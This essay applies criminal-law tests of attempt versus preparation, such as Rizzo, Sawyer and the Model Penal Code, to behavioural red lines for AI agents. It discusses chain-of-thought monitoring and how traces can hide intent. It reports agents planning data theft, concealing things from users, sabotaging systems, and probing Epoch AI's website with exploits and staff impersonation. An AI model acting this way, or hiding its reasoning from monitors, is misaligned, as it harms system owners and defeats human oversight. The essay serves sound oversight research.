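# Attempt, preparation and the substantial-step test applied to AI agents

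## How criminal law separates preparation from attempt

An attempt is a crime that someone has begun but not completed. A woman who shoots at her neighbour and misses is guilty of attempted murder. Only wishing the neighbour dead is not a crime, and looking at guns in a shop with that wish in mind is usually not one either. Lawyers call early steps like visiting the shop preparation, meaning acts that make a later crime possible but do not yet amount to an attempt. Attempt, conspiracy and solicitation are inchoate offences, which are crimes of moving towards another crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2025), an overview of US federal law, courts recognised attempt as a general crime only in the nineteenth century. They have disagreed ever since about where preparation ends.

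People who supervise AI agents face a similar question. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps to pursue a task. Suppose an agent working inside a company's network has drafted a plan to copy customer records out of it, tested which databases its login will open, or obtained money for a server to hold the records. No records have left the network and nobody has been harmed. Has the agent attempted to take the records, or only prepared to?

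A behavioural red line is a kind of conduct by an AI system that triggers a fixed response, such as halting the system, reporting it or withdrawing it from use. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of ability that triggers safeguards whether or not the system has misbehaved. A developer can check a capability threshold by measuring what a model can do, but setting a behavioural red line means deciding which acts count and how early. Courts have long experience with that kind of decision. They cannot convict an AI agent, which is not a legal person, but attempt law provides thresholds that judges have tried out on real cases, along with the objections to each.

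### Intent and an act

Under American law, an attempt has two elements, an intent and an act. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sets them out in *Attempts*, a set of model jury instructions with commentary current to May 2026. Jurors must find that the defendant intended to commit the crime and that he did "some overt act that was a substantial step" towards it.

Attempt requires purpose, which means that the person's conduct must aim at completing the crime. Weisberg (2015) points out in *The Story of Rizzo* that a person whose grossly reckless act happens to kill somebody may be guilty of murder, but if by chance nobody dies, there is no crime of reckless attempted murder. For an AI agent, "purpose" can only be a working term, and anyone who uses it has to state the evidence for it each time.

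Medieval English law apparently did not always require an act when the intent was clear. The Congressional Research Service quotes Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, on an ancient rule under which a man who tried to rob was a felon because courts took the will for the deed. Hale added that the rule had been obsolete since the fourteenth century. Modern courts require an act partly as evidence, because intent is hard to prove, people boast and fantasise, and conduct gives a jury something to check the talk against. The Sixth Circuit also speaks of "the danger of convicting for mere thoughts, desires, or motives", a concern about liberty as much as about error. CALI's *Inchoate Offenses*, a chapter in an open criminal law casebook, describes a recurring fear that inchoate offences are more or less "thought crimes", and treats the long struggle to define the necessary conduct as a response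 to that fear. The law also leaves room for a change of heart. Someone who has bought a gun can still decide not to use it, and a law that punished the purchase as attempted murder would treat that person like someone who went ahead.

These reasons apply unevenly to AI agents. The need for evidence of purpose is at least as great, since an agent's purpose is harder to establish than a person's. Freedom of thought protects people, so a company does not violate it by reading its own agent's drafts and stopping the agent because of them, though it may well misread the drafts. The chance of a change of heart still matters in practice, because some agents do stop on their own, and an overseer who halts an agent very early won't learn whether it would have done so.

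### From the last act to the substantial step

The strictest rule is the last-act test, under which a person has attempted a crime only after doing everything he or she meant to do, such as firing the gun or serving the poisoned drink. In a 1950 opinion that CALI reprints in part, Judge Learned Hand called a version of this test "a neat doctrine" but declined to follow it. Agents had arrested the defendant, Judith Coplon, while she was carrying classified documents in her handbag to give to a foreigner. Although she had not handed them over, Hand had no doubt that she had passed from preparation to attempt. He thought that there "obviously can be, no definite line" between the two. The last-act test does provide a definite line, but it requires police who want a conviction to wait until there is almost nothing left to prevent.

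Holmes (1901), in *Commonwealth v. Peaslee*, explained how a court could draw the line earlier. Lincoln Peaslee, who painted and repaired carriages in Massachusetts, was in debt and had insured his goods for much more than they were worth. In his workshop he arranged turpentine, wood shavings and boxes so that a lit candle, set in a pan of the turpentine, would burn down in a few hours and start a fire. The candle stood on a shelf about six feet away. Peaslee offered a young employee $25, then $50, to go and light it, but the employee refused. Later the two men drove towards the building, but a quarter of a mile away Peaslee said he had changed his mind and turned back.

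Holmes described the clear cases as those in which the would-be criminal "has done his last act", as when the police put out the burning candle, the pistol misses, or the pickpocket finds an empty pocket. If further acts are needed, he wrote, the person may still change his mind, and the law generally does not punish preparation alone. But he called the matter "a question of degree", and someone who has come close enough to the crime can be guilty even if completing it would take a further act of will. Collecting materials in a room with no present intent to light them would be too remote. A defendant who meant to set the fire himself must have intended to do so without much delay, at a time and place where he was able to. The court set aside Peaslee's conviction because the prosecutors had left his offer to the employee out of the acts they charged. Holmes thought a jury might have convicted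 him under a proper indictment.

This approach takes its name from Holmes's 1912 dissent in Hyde v. United States: "There must be dangerous proximity to success." His example of conduct that falls short was agreeing to murder a man fifty miles away and then buying a pistol. In his earlier book *The Common Law*, Holmes had listed three considerations: how close the danger was, how serious the harm would be and how much alarm the conduct caused. The Congressional Research Service finds that this view still prevails in federal cases. The worse the completed crime would be, the earlier courts will find an attempt. Anyone writing red lines for AI agents could use the same sliding scale, drawing the line earlier for conduct that leads towards a pathogen than for conduct that leads towards a spam campaign.

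Courts have also used a variant, the indispensable-element test, under which a person has not committed an attempt if they do not yet control something the crime requires.

Under the unequivocality test, a court decides whether the conduct alone, without any confession, shows what the person intended. The Sixth Circuit still uses a form of this test when undercover officers sell a defendant fake drugs. The defendant's acts must mark the conduct as criminal "without any reliance on the accompanying mens rea" (the guilty mind), and they should not be commonplace things that law-abiding people also do. The test protects the innocent very well but misses much criminal conduct, because the early stages of most crimes look like ordinary life. An agent's misconduct would often look like ordinary work in its early stages too, since well-behaved agents routinely check what their logins give them access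 to. Under the related abnormal-step test, a court decides whether the person has gone past the point where a normal citizen would have reconsidered and stopped.

Most American law now uses some version of the substantial-step test. The test comes from section 5.01, *Criminal Attempt*, of the Model Penal Code, a model statute approved in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. A substantial step is a significant act in a planned course of conduct that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. As the Sixth Circuit explains, the act need not be enough to establish the intent, which may rest on other evidence. The act must still support that evidence, whereas under the unequivocality test it must establish the intent by itself.

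United States v. Mandujano, a 1974 heroin case, illustrates the test. In CALI's account, Roy Mandujano, who ran a bar in San Antonio, offered to find an ounce of heroin for a customer who was an undercover police officer. He made some telephone calls without result, then took $650 from the officer and went out to see a supplier. An hour later he returned the money, saying he had not found the man. The trial judge had told the jury that a person who plans a crime, or obtains the means to commit it, may have done no more than prepare. The jury did not find that he had made the calls to obtain a source for this deal, but it found that asking for and taking the money was an act in furtherance of the crime, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. Under the judge's instruction, an AI agent's written plan and its efforts to obtain tools or funds would normally count as preparation. Taking the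 $650 was different because it tied Mandujano to a particular sale and a waiting buyer.

American courts interpret "substantial step" differently. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Attempt*, conduct must strongly corroborate the intent and "unequivocally demonstrate that the crime will take place unless interrupted by independent circumstances". This draws on both the unequivocality and proximity tests. A Congressional Research Service overview includes a 2023 decision in which the Sixth Circuit reviewed four substantial-step cases and found that all the defendants had finished planning, had the means to act and meant to act very soon. The Tenth Circuit has held that a defendant can take a substantial step even if major steps remain. The overview also quotes the legal scholar Norman Abrams, who considers the corroboration requirement, as the Code's drafters read it, "a fairly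 weak limitation". The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 3 of the Revised Criminal Code* (2017) kept the older rule for Washington instead of adopting the substantial-step test. Its definition requires a person to be "dangerously close" to the offence and to have done more than take a substantial step.

In English law, section 1 of the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 makes a person guilty of attempting an offence if, intending to commit it, they do an act that is "more than merely preparatory to the commission of the offence". Under section 22 of the German Criminal Code, a person attempts an offence when, as they understand the act, they immediately set about carrying it out.

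The last-act, dangerous-proximity and indispensable-element tests and the German rule measure what remains to be done. The substantial-step, unequivocality and abnormal-step tests measure what the person has already done. The English phrase falls between the two groups, since a court examines the act but compares it with the offence still to come. The difference matters more for software than for people. To judge what remains, an overseer has to know which steps the agent will take, and an agent three steps from a harmful result may take them in a few seconds. An overseer can read a log of what the agent has done at any time, but it is hard to infer the agent's purpose from it.

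### The Model Penal Code's seven examples

Section 5.01(1) of the Model Penal Code describes three ways of committing an attempt. Paragraph (a) covers a person who purposely does something that would be the crime if the circumstances were as he believes them to be, such as buying goods that he wrongly thinks are stolen. This paragraph is the main reason impossibility rarely works as a defence in places that follow the Code. For crimes that consist in causing a result, like murder, paragraph (b) covers anyone who acts with the purpose of causing the result, or in the belief that the act will cause it, without further conduct on their part. Examples of such a complete attempt are a shot that misses and an agent's command to delete a company's backups that fails because somebody has locked the files. Paragraph (c), the substantial-step test, covers a person who still has something left to do,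 so disputes about whether conduct was only preparation arise under it.

Section 5.01(2) lists seven kinds of conduct that can qualify as a substantial step under paragraph (c). Each has a rough counterpart in what an AI agent might do.

| Conduct on the list | Counterpart in an AI agent's conduct |
|---|---|
| Lying in wait for the intended victim, searching for them or following them | Watching a network for the moment when a particular administrator logs in |
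| Luring the victim to the place of the crime | Sending an employee a link to a false login page |
| Reconnoitring the place | Scanning the target system for open connections and weak passwords |
| Unlawfully entering a building, vehicle or enclosure | Logging in to a system outside the agent's scope, meaning the systems and actions that its task permits |
| Possessing materials made specially for the crime, or of no lawful use to the person in the circumstances | Keeping a program written to break into that one system |
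| Possessing, collecting or making materials at or near the place, for no lawful purpose | Storing copied passwords on a machine inside the target network |
| Getting an innocent person to carry out part of the crime | Asking a second agent, which has no information about the aim, to run the damaging command |

The drafters specified that conduct on the list can count as an attempt only if it is "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose". For example, an agent's scan of a network is reconnaissance if other evidence points to a plan to break in, but it is assigned work if the agent's operator asked for a security check. The scan may also be a mistake by an agent that misread its instructions, in which case it does not corroborate a criminal purpose.

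The list also has a procedural effect, which Weisberg regards as the Code's real innovation. If the evidence shows listed conduct that strongly corroborates the defendant's criminal purpose, the judge may not dismiss the case as legally insufficient, and the jury decides it. Conduct that is not on the list can also qualify as a substantial step. A monitoring system could similarly use a list to send certain acts to a human reviewer without judging them itself.

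Under the list, the result for the agent in the company's network depends on what it did. Drafting a plan is not on the list. Testing a login resembles reconnaissance if the databases are the target and other evidence shows a purpose to take the records. Money has many lawful uses, so it would count as material for the crime only if the agent had no legitimate reason to hold it.

### The search for the payroll man

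Law teachers most often compare the tests using *People v. Rizzo*, which New York's highest court decided in 1927. On 14 January of that year, Charles Rizzo and three other men set out to rob Charles Rao, who carried the payroll for the United Lathing Company, a building firm. The payroll was about $1,200, though Rizzo had guessed several thousand. According to Weisberg, who went back to the trial record, the men used a car that one of them had stolen and fitted with different number plates, and two of them carried loaded revolvers. They drove from one Bronx building site to another and found nobody with a payroll. Rizzo went into the bank alone and asked a clerk whether Rao had collected the money yet, which he had not. Two policemen noticed the car, followed it for a couple of miles and arrested the men at a site on 180th Street, shortly before Rao turned up.

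A jury convicted all four of attempted robbery. Rizzo appealed and lost in the intermediate court, where two judges dissented. Martin (1927), in the lower court's *People v. Rizzo*, wrote that the men "had left nothing undone" and had failed only because the detectives were alert. The highest court reversed unanimously. Crane (1927), in *People v. Rizzo*, accepted that Rizzo meant to commit robbery if he got the chance, but held that an attempt requires acts so near to the crime that in all reasonable probability it would have happened "but for timely interference". The men were still looking for Rao, and Crane compared them to burglars caught "hunting about the streets for the building not knowing where it was".

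Rizzo is clearly not guilty under the last-act test, because the men had yet to find Rao, draw their guns and demand the money. Crane applied the dangerous-proximity test, citing both Peaslee and Hyde, and the result was an acquittal. The margin was narrow, since Rao arrived so soon after the police that the men might have robbed him if the police had come later. Martin and Crane relied on the same earlier New York decision, People v. Sullivan, for opposite results. Courts elsewhere have applied the proximity standard to earlier conduct. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission cites a Washington case in which a robber whom police arrested blocks away from his target bank was guilty of attempt, though he, unlike Rizzo's group, knew where to find his target. Rizzo is also not guilty under the indispensable-element test, because nobody had drawn the payroll from the bank.

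The unequivocality test probably favours him as well. At the trial, a defence lawyer asked the main police witness whether the men had done anything towards a hold-up apart from riding in a car and one of them entering an unfinished building. The officer answered, "No, sir." The revolvers make the men's conduct look more criminal, but they do not point to a robbery of Rao. The abnormal-step test counts against him, because normal citizens would abandon such a plan well before they put false plates on a stolen car and took loaded guns to look for a paymaster.

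Under the substantial-step test, Rizzo and the other men would very likely be convicted. Searching for the intended victim is the first item on the test's list, and the visits to the bank and the building sites look like reconnaissance. Weisberg concludes that the men "would not have fared well" under it. But the driving corroborates a purpose that the jury knew about mainly from confessions. The police had hit Rizzo with a blackjack before he confessed, and he said that they beat him again at the station. A modern court might well exclude the statements, leaving much less for the conduct to corroborate. An English court would probably agree with Crane and treat the search as the last part of preparation, though the wording of the 1981 Act does not settle the question. A German court would have trouble finding that men who had not located their victim were immediately setting about robbing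 him.

Whether the same afternoon's drive counts as an attempt therefore depends on the test, even though nobody in either appeal court doubted what the men intended. A red line that simply forbids "attempted" intrusion has the same problem. Two careful reviewers could read one agent's log, agree on what the agent was trying to do, and still disagree about whether it had crossed the line.

### Punishing and triggering a response

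Crane opened his judgment by praising the police, who had done "excellent work in this case by preventing the commission of a serious crime", but he held that there had been no attempt. He could consistently do both because the state needs different grounds to stop someone than to punish him. The police can follow a car without proving that anyone in it deserves punishment. Rizzo was sentenced to seven and a half to fifteen years, and one of his companions to twenty-five. To justify such sentences, the state has to show that the person deserves them by proving a guilty purpose and sufficiently serious conduct.

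As Weisberg explains, American law requires stronger grounds for each step from police surveillance to conviction. Officers may follow a car without giving any reason. Since the Supreme Court's 1968 decision in Terry v. Ohio, they may briefly stop people they reasonably suspect are about to commit a crime, and search them for weapons if the officers fear they are armed. A full arrest requires probable cause to believe that a crime has occurred, and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Modern officers who met Rizzo's car could therefore lawfully break up the robbery if they had reasonable suspicion, whether or not anyone had yet committed an attempt.

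A behavioural red line can work like any of these stages, and how much has to be shown depends on the response. If crossing the line only pauses the agent and brings a human to look at the log, nobody is blamed, and a mistake loses only some work. An overseer can therefore defend placing such a line well within what a criminal court would call preparation, such as at an unrequested scan or a login outside the agent's scope. Pausing the agent before judging whether it made an attempt also reduces the pressure to wait for proof. Weisberg observes that where courts draw the line late, police may be tempted to wait until they are sure of a conviction, and risk arriving too late for the victim. An operator who may halt an agent only after proving an attempt would face the same temptation.

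A line drawn early in the course of conduct still needs a standard. Weisberg doubts that what the officers saw of Rizzo's car gave them even reasonable suspicion; they were lucky in whom they stopped. CALI warns that widening the law of unfinished crimes gives more discretion to the officials who enforce it. For AI agents, the more likely problem is too many alerts. A rule that pauses an agent whenever it tests a permission would constantly interrupt agents doing what their users want, and the people who review the alerts would soon stop reading them closely.

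The reasons for the criminal rule apply again when the response is more serious. Withdrawing a model from every customer, or reporting to a regulator that it tried to break into a hospital, relies on a claim about what the system was trying to do, and people outside the company will act on that claim. An unexplained scan is weak evidence for such a response, so it is reasonable to apply the Model Penal Code's standard and require conduct that strongly corroborates the claimed purpose.

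## Written plans: the Sawyer case and AI reasoning traces

Criminal law does not punish thoughts. A written plan is harder to classify because writing is an act, but courts tend to treat a diary or plan as evidence of what its author intended and look for a separate act. In 2018, Vermont's Supreme Court took this approach to a plan for a school shooting, and the state legislature changed the law within weeks.

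### The plan to attack Fair Haven Union High School

In February 2018 police arrested Jack Sawyer, an 18-year-old from Poultney, Vermont, who had planned a mass shooting at his former high school. People around him had worried for years. WGBH's *A Vermont Teen Planned a School Shooting* (2019) reports that he wrote a term paper on the Columbine shooting, and that in the spring of 2016 school staff, counsellors and police began working with his family on a plan to keep him and others safe. He dropped out on the day he was due to discuss it with the principal. Later that year he went to a residential treatment school in Maine.

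By early 2018 Sawyer was back in Vermont and had written his plan in a journal. The Addison Independent reports that he allegedly bought a shotgun and ammunition in Rutland days before his arrest, did target practice with the gun, obtained $500 in Bitcoin to buy an AR-15 rifle anonymously on the dark web, and looked through the school's calendar to pick a date, 14 March. The prosecutor said Sawyer had told police that he wanted to kill as many students as possible.

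Prosecutors charged Sawyer with four attempted crimes, three of them punishable by life imprisonment. Vermont can hold a defendant without bail on such charges if the evidence of guilt is great, and the trial judge, Thomas Zonay, ruled that it was. Zonay gave weight to Sawyer's commitment to the plan and his record of achieving his goals. He wrote that without police intervention, Sawyer's acts were "likely, if not assured, to end in the consummation of his crimes". Sawyer's lawyer replied that Sawyer had made preparations but had taken no concrete step that would count as an attempt under state law (Associated Press, 2018).

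On 11 April 2018, the Vermont Supreme Court agreed with the lawyer in *State v. Sawyer*. It held that the evidence was not great that Sawyer's acts, alone or together, met Vermont's definition of an attempt. The judges relied on a line of the court's own decisions that began more than a century earlier with *State v. Hurley*, in which a prisoner had obtained hacksaws for a jailbreak but had not used them. Under those decisions, preparation alone is not an attempt, however firm the intent. Sawyer similarly had a shotgun but had not begun the attack, and the date he had chosen was still about a month away.

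During the oral argument, Justice Eaton asked the prosecutor when planning had turned into attempt. She answered, according to VTDigger, that it was when Sawyer travelled back to Vermont from Maine. This was a weak place to draw the line, since a journey home looks the same whatever the traveller intends. At the other extreme, Matthew Valerio, who heads Vermont's public defenders, told VPR that he could sit all day with a list of people he disliked and talk about hurting them, and that this would be "fantasy" and no crime. He was right about the principle, but Sawyer had gone well beyond thought by buying ammunition. The court concluded that he had still not gone far enough for an attempt.

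The ruling concerned bail and did not decide whether Sawyer was guilty. But prosecutors soon dropped the most serious charges, including three counts of attempted murder, because they thought the ruling had made those charges "untenable", VTDigger reported.

Sawyer would have been much more likely to be convicted under the substantial-step test. None of the Model Penal Code's seven examples of a substantial step fits his conduct exactly, since he had no need to scout a school he had attended and a shotgun has lawful uses. But conduct outside the list can qualify, and the journal and the police interview were ample evidence of intent. Buying a shotgun and practising with it do little by themselves to corroborate that intent, because both are ordinary in Vermont. Getting money for an untraceable rifle and searching a school calendar for a date corroborate it much more, because they match the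 details of the plan.

A jury could reasonably have convicted him on that basis, though an appeal court might have hesitated to uphold the conviction. Unlike the defendants in the Sixth Circuit's four cases, Sawyer had not clearly finished planning. He still lacked the rifle and, according to the prosecutor, had said that he could change the plan. In Indiana, where attempt does require a substantial step, a trial court found that a boy with a similar plot had attempted aggravated battery. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary of *B.T.E. v. State* (2018), he had plotted for several months to shoot up and blow up his high school, chosen two classmates to die and taken several steps towards doing it.

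### Vermont's new offence

Vermont's legislature created a separate offence for the gravest crimes rather than lowering the threshold for every attempted crime. The state's House of Representatives approved the bill on 2 May, three weeks after the ruling. *House Gives Swift Approval to Domestic Terrorism Bill* (Walters, 2018) described it as creating a new crime of planning an act of domestic terrorism. The governor signed it on 21 May (Vermont Legislature, *An act relating to domestic terrorism*, 2018).

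The offence requires more than planning. Under the current text, the Vermont Legislature's *Domestic Terrorism*, a person must take "a substantial step to commit a violation of the criminal laws", or actually commit one, intending either to cause death or serious bodily injury to multiple people or to threaten a civilian population with mass destruction, mass killings or kidnapping. Justia's *2025 Vermont Statutes* (2025) defines a substantial step as conduct "strongly corroborative of the actor's intent to complete the commission of the offense", which comes almost word for word from the Model Penal Code. The maximum sentence is 20 years, and a person who completely and voluntarily gives up the crime has a defence.

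Sawyer's purchases and research would probably satisfy this definition, although the new offence could not apply to him because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under criminal laws passed after they acted. His journal alone would still not be enough, because the legislature, though reacting to a planned massacre, kept the requirement of conduct and used the plan to interpret that conduct.

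### Four kinds of plan

An AI agent's closest equivalent to Sawyer's journal is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do, before it acts. The comparison is imperfect because Sawyer could have made his plan without writing, whereas a model often has to write to reason at length. An agent's harmful plan can also exist in several forms that differ in how closely they resemble a thought or an act.

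Suppose that the agent in the company's network is writing a sales report. In its trace, it notes that it could copy all the customer records to an outside server but that its task does not cover this, and it goes back to the report. It has considered an idea and rejected it, which resembles thought. Overseers should want this kind of thought, since an agent that never notices a forbidden option cannot decide against it. Setting a red line here would also produce a great many alerts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, includes a test on very difficult hacking exercises. The older GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and the possibility of contacting them in 43% of the runs that OpenAI sampled. GPT-6 Astra did so in under 4% of runs, and arguably tried to make contact in only 0.2%.

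If the trace ends with a decision to copy the records that night, the agent has adopted the plan. The human counterpart is a firm intention, which is still a thought. To tell whether a plan has been adopted, a reviewer has to find where deliberation turns into a decision. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful behaviour in traces, labels them sentence by sentence. It labels questions about what a user wants, or whether helping is permissible, as neutral while they stay open. A sentence that answers such a question in favour of going ahead, often after a word like "but" or "however", is no longer neutral. The benchmark deals with harmful requests from users, but a reviewer could look for the same change when the plan is the agent's own.

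An agent can later reverse such a turn, or a refusal. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested several companies' models on simulated hacking tasks. Some models stopped planning an attack on one target after reasoning about the harm to real people, but later attacked a different target.

When an agent saves a plan to a file or sends it to another agent, the plan is no longer only in its reasoning trace. Saving a file is an action, and it can matter more for an agent than writing a journal did for Sawyer. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their earlier work with a summary and continue from that, so an agent may depend on a saved note to continue its plan. Still, a file that only the agent will read does nothing yet to the victim, and it is fair to treat it as Vermont treated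 the journal. Sending the plan to another agent is closer to a criminal act. Asking somebody else to commit a crime, as Peaslee asked his employee, can be the separate offence of solicitation. The second agent may also carry out the plan without the first doing anything more.

An agent that has started to collect the records or opened a connection to the outside server has taken the first step of the plan. Like Sawyer's purchase of the shotgun, this is an act, and whether it goes beyond preparation again depends on the test.

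Much like the Vermont statute, OpenAI's severity scale treats conduct as more serious when it is part of a plan. The company's automated monitor assigns level 3 to misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It reserves level 4, the highest, for behaviour it judges to be part of a broader misaligned plan. In a comparison of Astra and Sol on 54,218 coding tasks, neither model received a level 4 flag.

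### Whether an adopted plan should count

The Vermont court could safely require more than preparation partly because the police had found Sawyer about a month before his chosen date. An agent that decides to copy the records may start within a second. If the overseer waits for an act, there may be no time to respond before the harm occurs.

The overseer also has evidence that police seldom get: a record of the plan as it forms. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model can't easily avoid producing this record. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which can reason through only a limited number of steps before it has to write something down. On a hard enough task, the trace therefore serves as working memory, and part of any complicated plan has to pass through it. The traces of misbehaving models have often included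 blunt phrases like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". Reading the trace also does not invade a private mind the way reading a diary does.

Some evidence suggests that the reasoning in a trace affects what an agent does next. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports experiments with agents in simple grid worlds described in text. The agents' preferences among possible actions sharpened around a commitment point. When the researchers transplanted the opening of the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the agent to choose, its action followed the transplanted text. Grid worlds are far simpler than company networks, but the result fits the idea that adopting a plan is a real event that a reviewer might be able to detect.

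However, a reasoning trace is an incomplete record. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways in which a trace can misrepresent a model's reasoning. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing, even though the words do not reflect that computation. Or it may hide information in word choices that look innocent. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found a version of the first problem in nine openly available models, which often kept writing out reasoning after they had internally settled on an answer, so apparent deliberation may come after the decision. The models were fairly small and the tasks were reasoning benchmarks, so the pattern may differ in large agents.

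A trace can also contain a harmful plan without showing that it is harmful. In the simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, models explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes two traces in which a model concealed something from a user. In one, the model openly planned a cover story. In the other, it described the concealment to itself as offering "a different perspective", so a monitor could easily have missed it.

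The gap is wider with the newest models. OpenAI reports that Astra's traces are less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, mostly because they are shorter and sometimes almost empty. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their traces, such as using only lowercase letters. In traces of roughly a thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its trace and still gave the right answer. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires, so long and difficult plans should still appear in its traces, though short ones may not.

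Traces can also look worse than the conduct that follows. On a set of impossible coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor wrongly suspected Sol in runs where Sol had tried a forbidden shortcut and then removed it. Agents may also fail to carry out plans they announce. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls this mismatch the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap" and notes that existing evaluations reveal little about it because they focus on whether the task succeeded.

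Finally, people ask models to write harmful plans for good reasons. A novelist may want a convincing bank robbery, and a security team may want an attack plan for its own network. An agent working for that team could adopt the plan in its trace, save it and send it to a second agent, all within its scope. The plan itself may reveal little about whether someone asked the agent for it. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, the testers instruct the agent to sabotage a system secretly, then delete that instruction from the record before the monitor reads it, so the sabotage appears to be the agent's own idea.

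This evidence supports treating an adopted plan as a reason to pause and investigate. A clear decision to act outside the agent's scope is good evidence of danger, though it sometimes has an innocent explanation, and its absence is much weaker evidence of safety. A rule that imposed serious consequences for adopted plans alone would mainly affect models that write their plans down, and would miss those that write little or use milder words.

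### Inquiry without a training penalty

Developers have a further reason to keep the response mild. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues found that penalising bad reasoning during training can lead a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. This can happen because reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever earned a high score. If a plan in the trace lowers the score, the model can raise it either by giving up the plan or by no longer writing it down.

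Some developers have exposed traces to this kind of pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined a case in which AI graders could see the traces when scoring some of OpenAI's training runs. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models. The reviewer mostly accepted OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small, but described how serious damage could escape notice. If a model mentioned power-seeking aims in one affected run in a thousand, and the grader marked down only those runs, the model could learn to leave out the aims while its traces stayed just as informative on every standard measure. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3% that the training had suppressed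 concerning statements of this kind.

Unreliable reasoning traces would make attempt law much harder to apply to agents, because the trace is often the best evidence of purpose. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that observers could see a model behave badly and wrongly conclude that it had not meant to. OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on traces.

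A plan can still trigger an inquiry. When the agent in the company's network decides to copy the customer records, the operator can pause it, check whether anyone asked for the copy, and look at the agent's files, messages and recent commands. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors with access to the agent's actions caught far more sabotage than monitors with access only to its reasoning trace, and a sensitive monitor with access to both missed almost none. Korbak and colleagues add that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the model can easily be made to try again. The school and the police in Fair Haven tried a similar approach in 2016, responding to warning signs with a safety plan and no punishment. Sawyer could leave that plan by dropping out of school, which a paused agent cannot do.

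Inquiry is hard to keep fully separate from training. Korbak and colleagues point out that using traces to find and fix flaws in training tasks can itself favour less revealing models over many rounds of training. The same could happen if a company repeatedly discarded versions of a model whose plans had set off alarms and kept the rest. Keeping the results of inquiries out of the training score removes the most direct pressure, but a developer also has to watch how those results affect which models it releases.

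## Probing a system: the agents on Epoch AI's website

An agent that tests a system's defences has gone beyond writing a plan, because its requests reach somebody else's computer. Agents did this three times in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI trends. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents were taking part in an outside alignment evaluation, a test of whether models behave as intended, involving the company Trajectory Labs. They probed the site, tried exploits (inputs that take advantage of software flaws) and impersonated staff, but did not access any private data.

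The agents failed to reach private data, but they may still have made an attempt. It is less clear what they would have been attempting. In England and the United States, knowingly getting into a computer without permission is a crime in itself. Someone who sends an exploit to a website may therefore have attempted unauthorised access while only preparing to steal the data behind it. Anyone writing a red line for AI agents has to specify the result it is meant to prevent. Sending an exploit could count as attempted intrusion, but attempted theft of private data would require something more, such as a request for particular records.

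### The man in the school

England's Court of Appeal dealt with a similar gap between getting into position and starting the crime in R v Geddes. LawTeacher's *R v Geddes* (2018) reports that Gary Geddes was in the toilets of a school with which he had no connection and, as he left, threw away a rucksack containing a knife, rope and masking tape. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment, or trying to detain somebody unlawfully.

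The Court of Appeal, led by Lord Bingham, quashed the conviction. According to *R v Gary William Geddes* (1996), a case note from the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, the court found that the rucksack's contents and the trespass were not enough evidence of an attempt. The judges had little doubt about what Geddes intended, but he had not approached or spoken to any pupil, and they concluded that he had only equipped himself and got ready.

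In the earlier case of *Regina v Campbell*, about a planned post office robbery, Watkins (1991) wrote that a person who has not even reached the place where he could commit the offence is extremely unlikely to have attempted it. Geddes had reached the place, but that was still not enough for an attempt. By contrast, LCCSA's *R v Chris Dagnall* (2003) describes a man who had begun to act against the victim herself. He approached a woman at a bus stop, put his arms around her, followed her when she walked away and overcame her resistance. The court found ample evidence of attempted rape.

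Under the Model Penal Code, Geddes's case would probably have gone to a jury. His conduct resembles three items on the Code's list of possible substantial steps: reconnoitring the place, entering it unlawfully and possessing materials there for no lawful purpose. The jury would still have had to find that his conduct strongly corroborated a purpose to detain a child. The rope and tape would have been stronger evidence of that purpose than his presence, since a man wandering around a school might be looking for something to steal.

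The English approach is hard to apply to AI agents. A person can study a school from across the road without approaching anyone in it, but an agent usually has to send requests to a website to learn about it. Contact with the target is therefore much weaker evidence of an attempt for an agent than for a person, and a reviewer has to look at what the requests were for.

### From reading permissions to entering

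In the mildest form of probing, which hardly counts as probing, an agent checks what its own login allows it to do on a system. Agents do this routinely during permitted work, and overseers should welcome it, because an agent that knows its limits is less likely to overstep them by accident.

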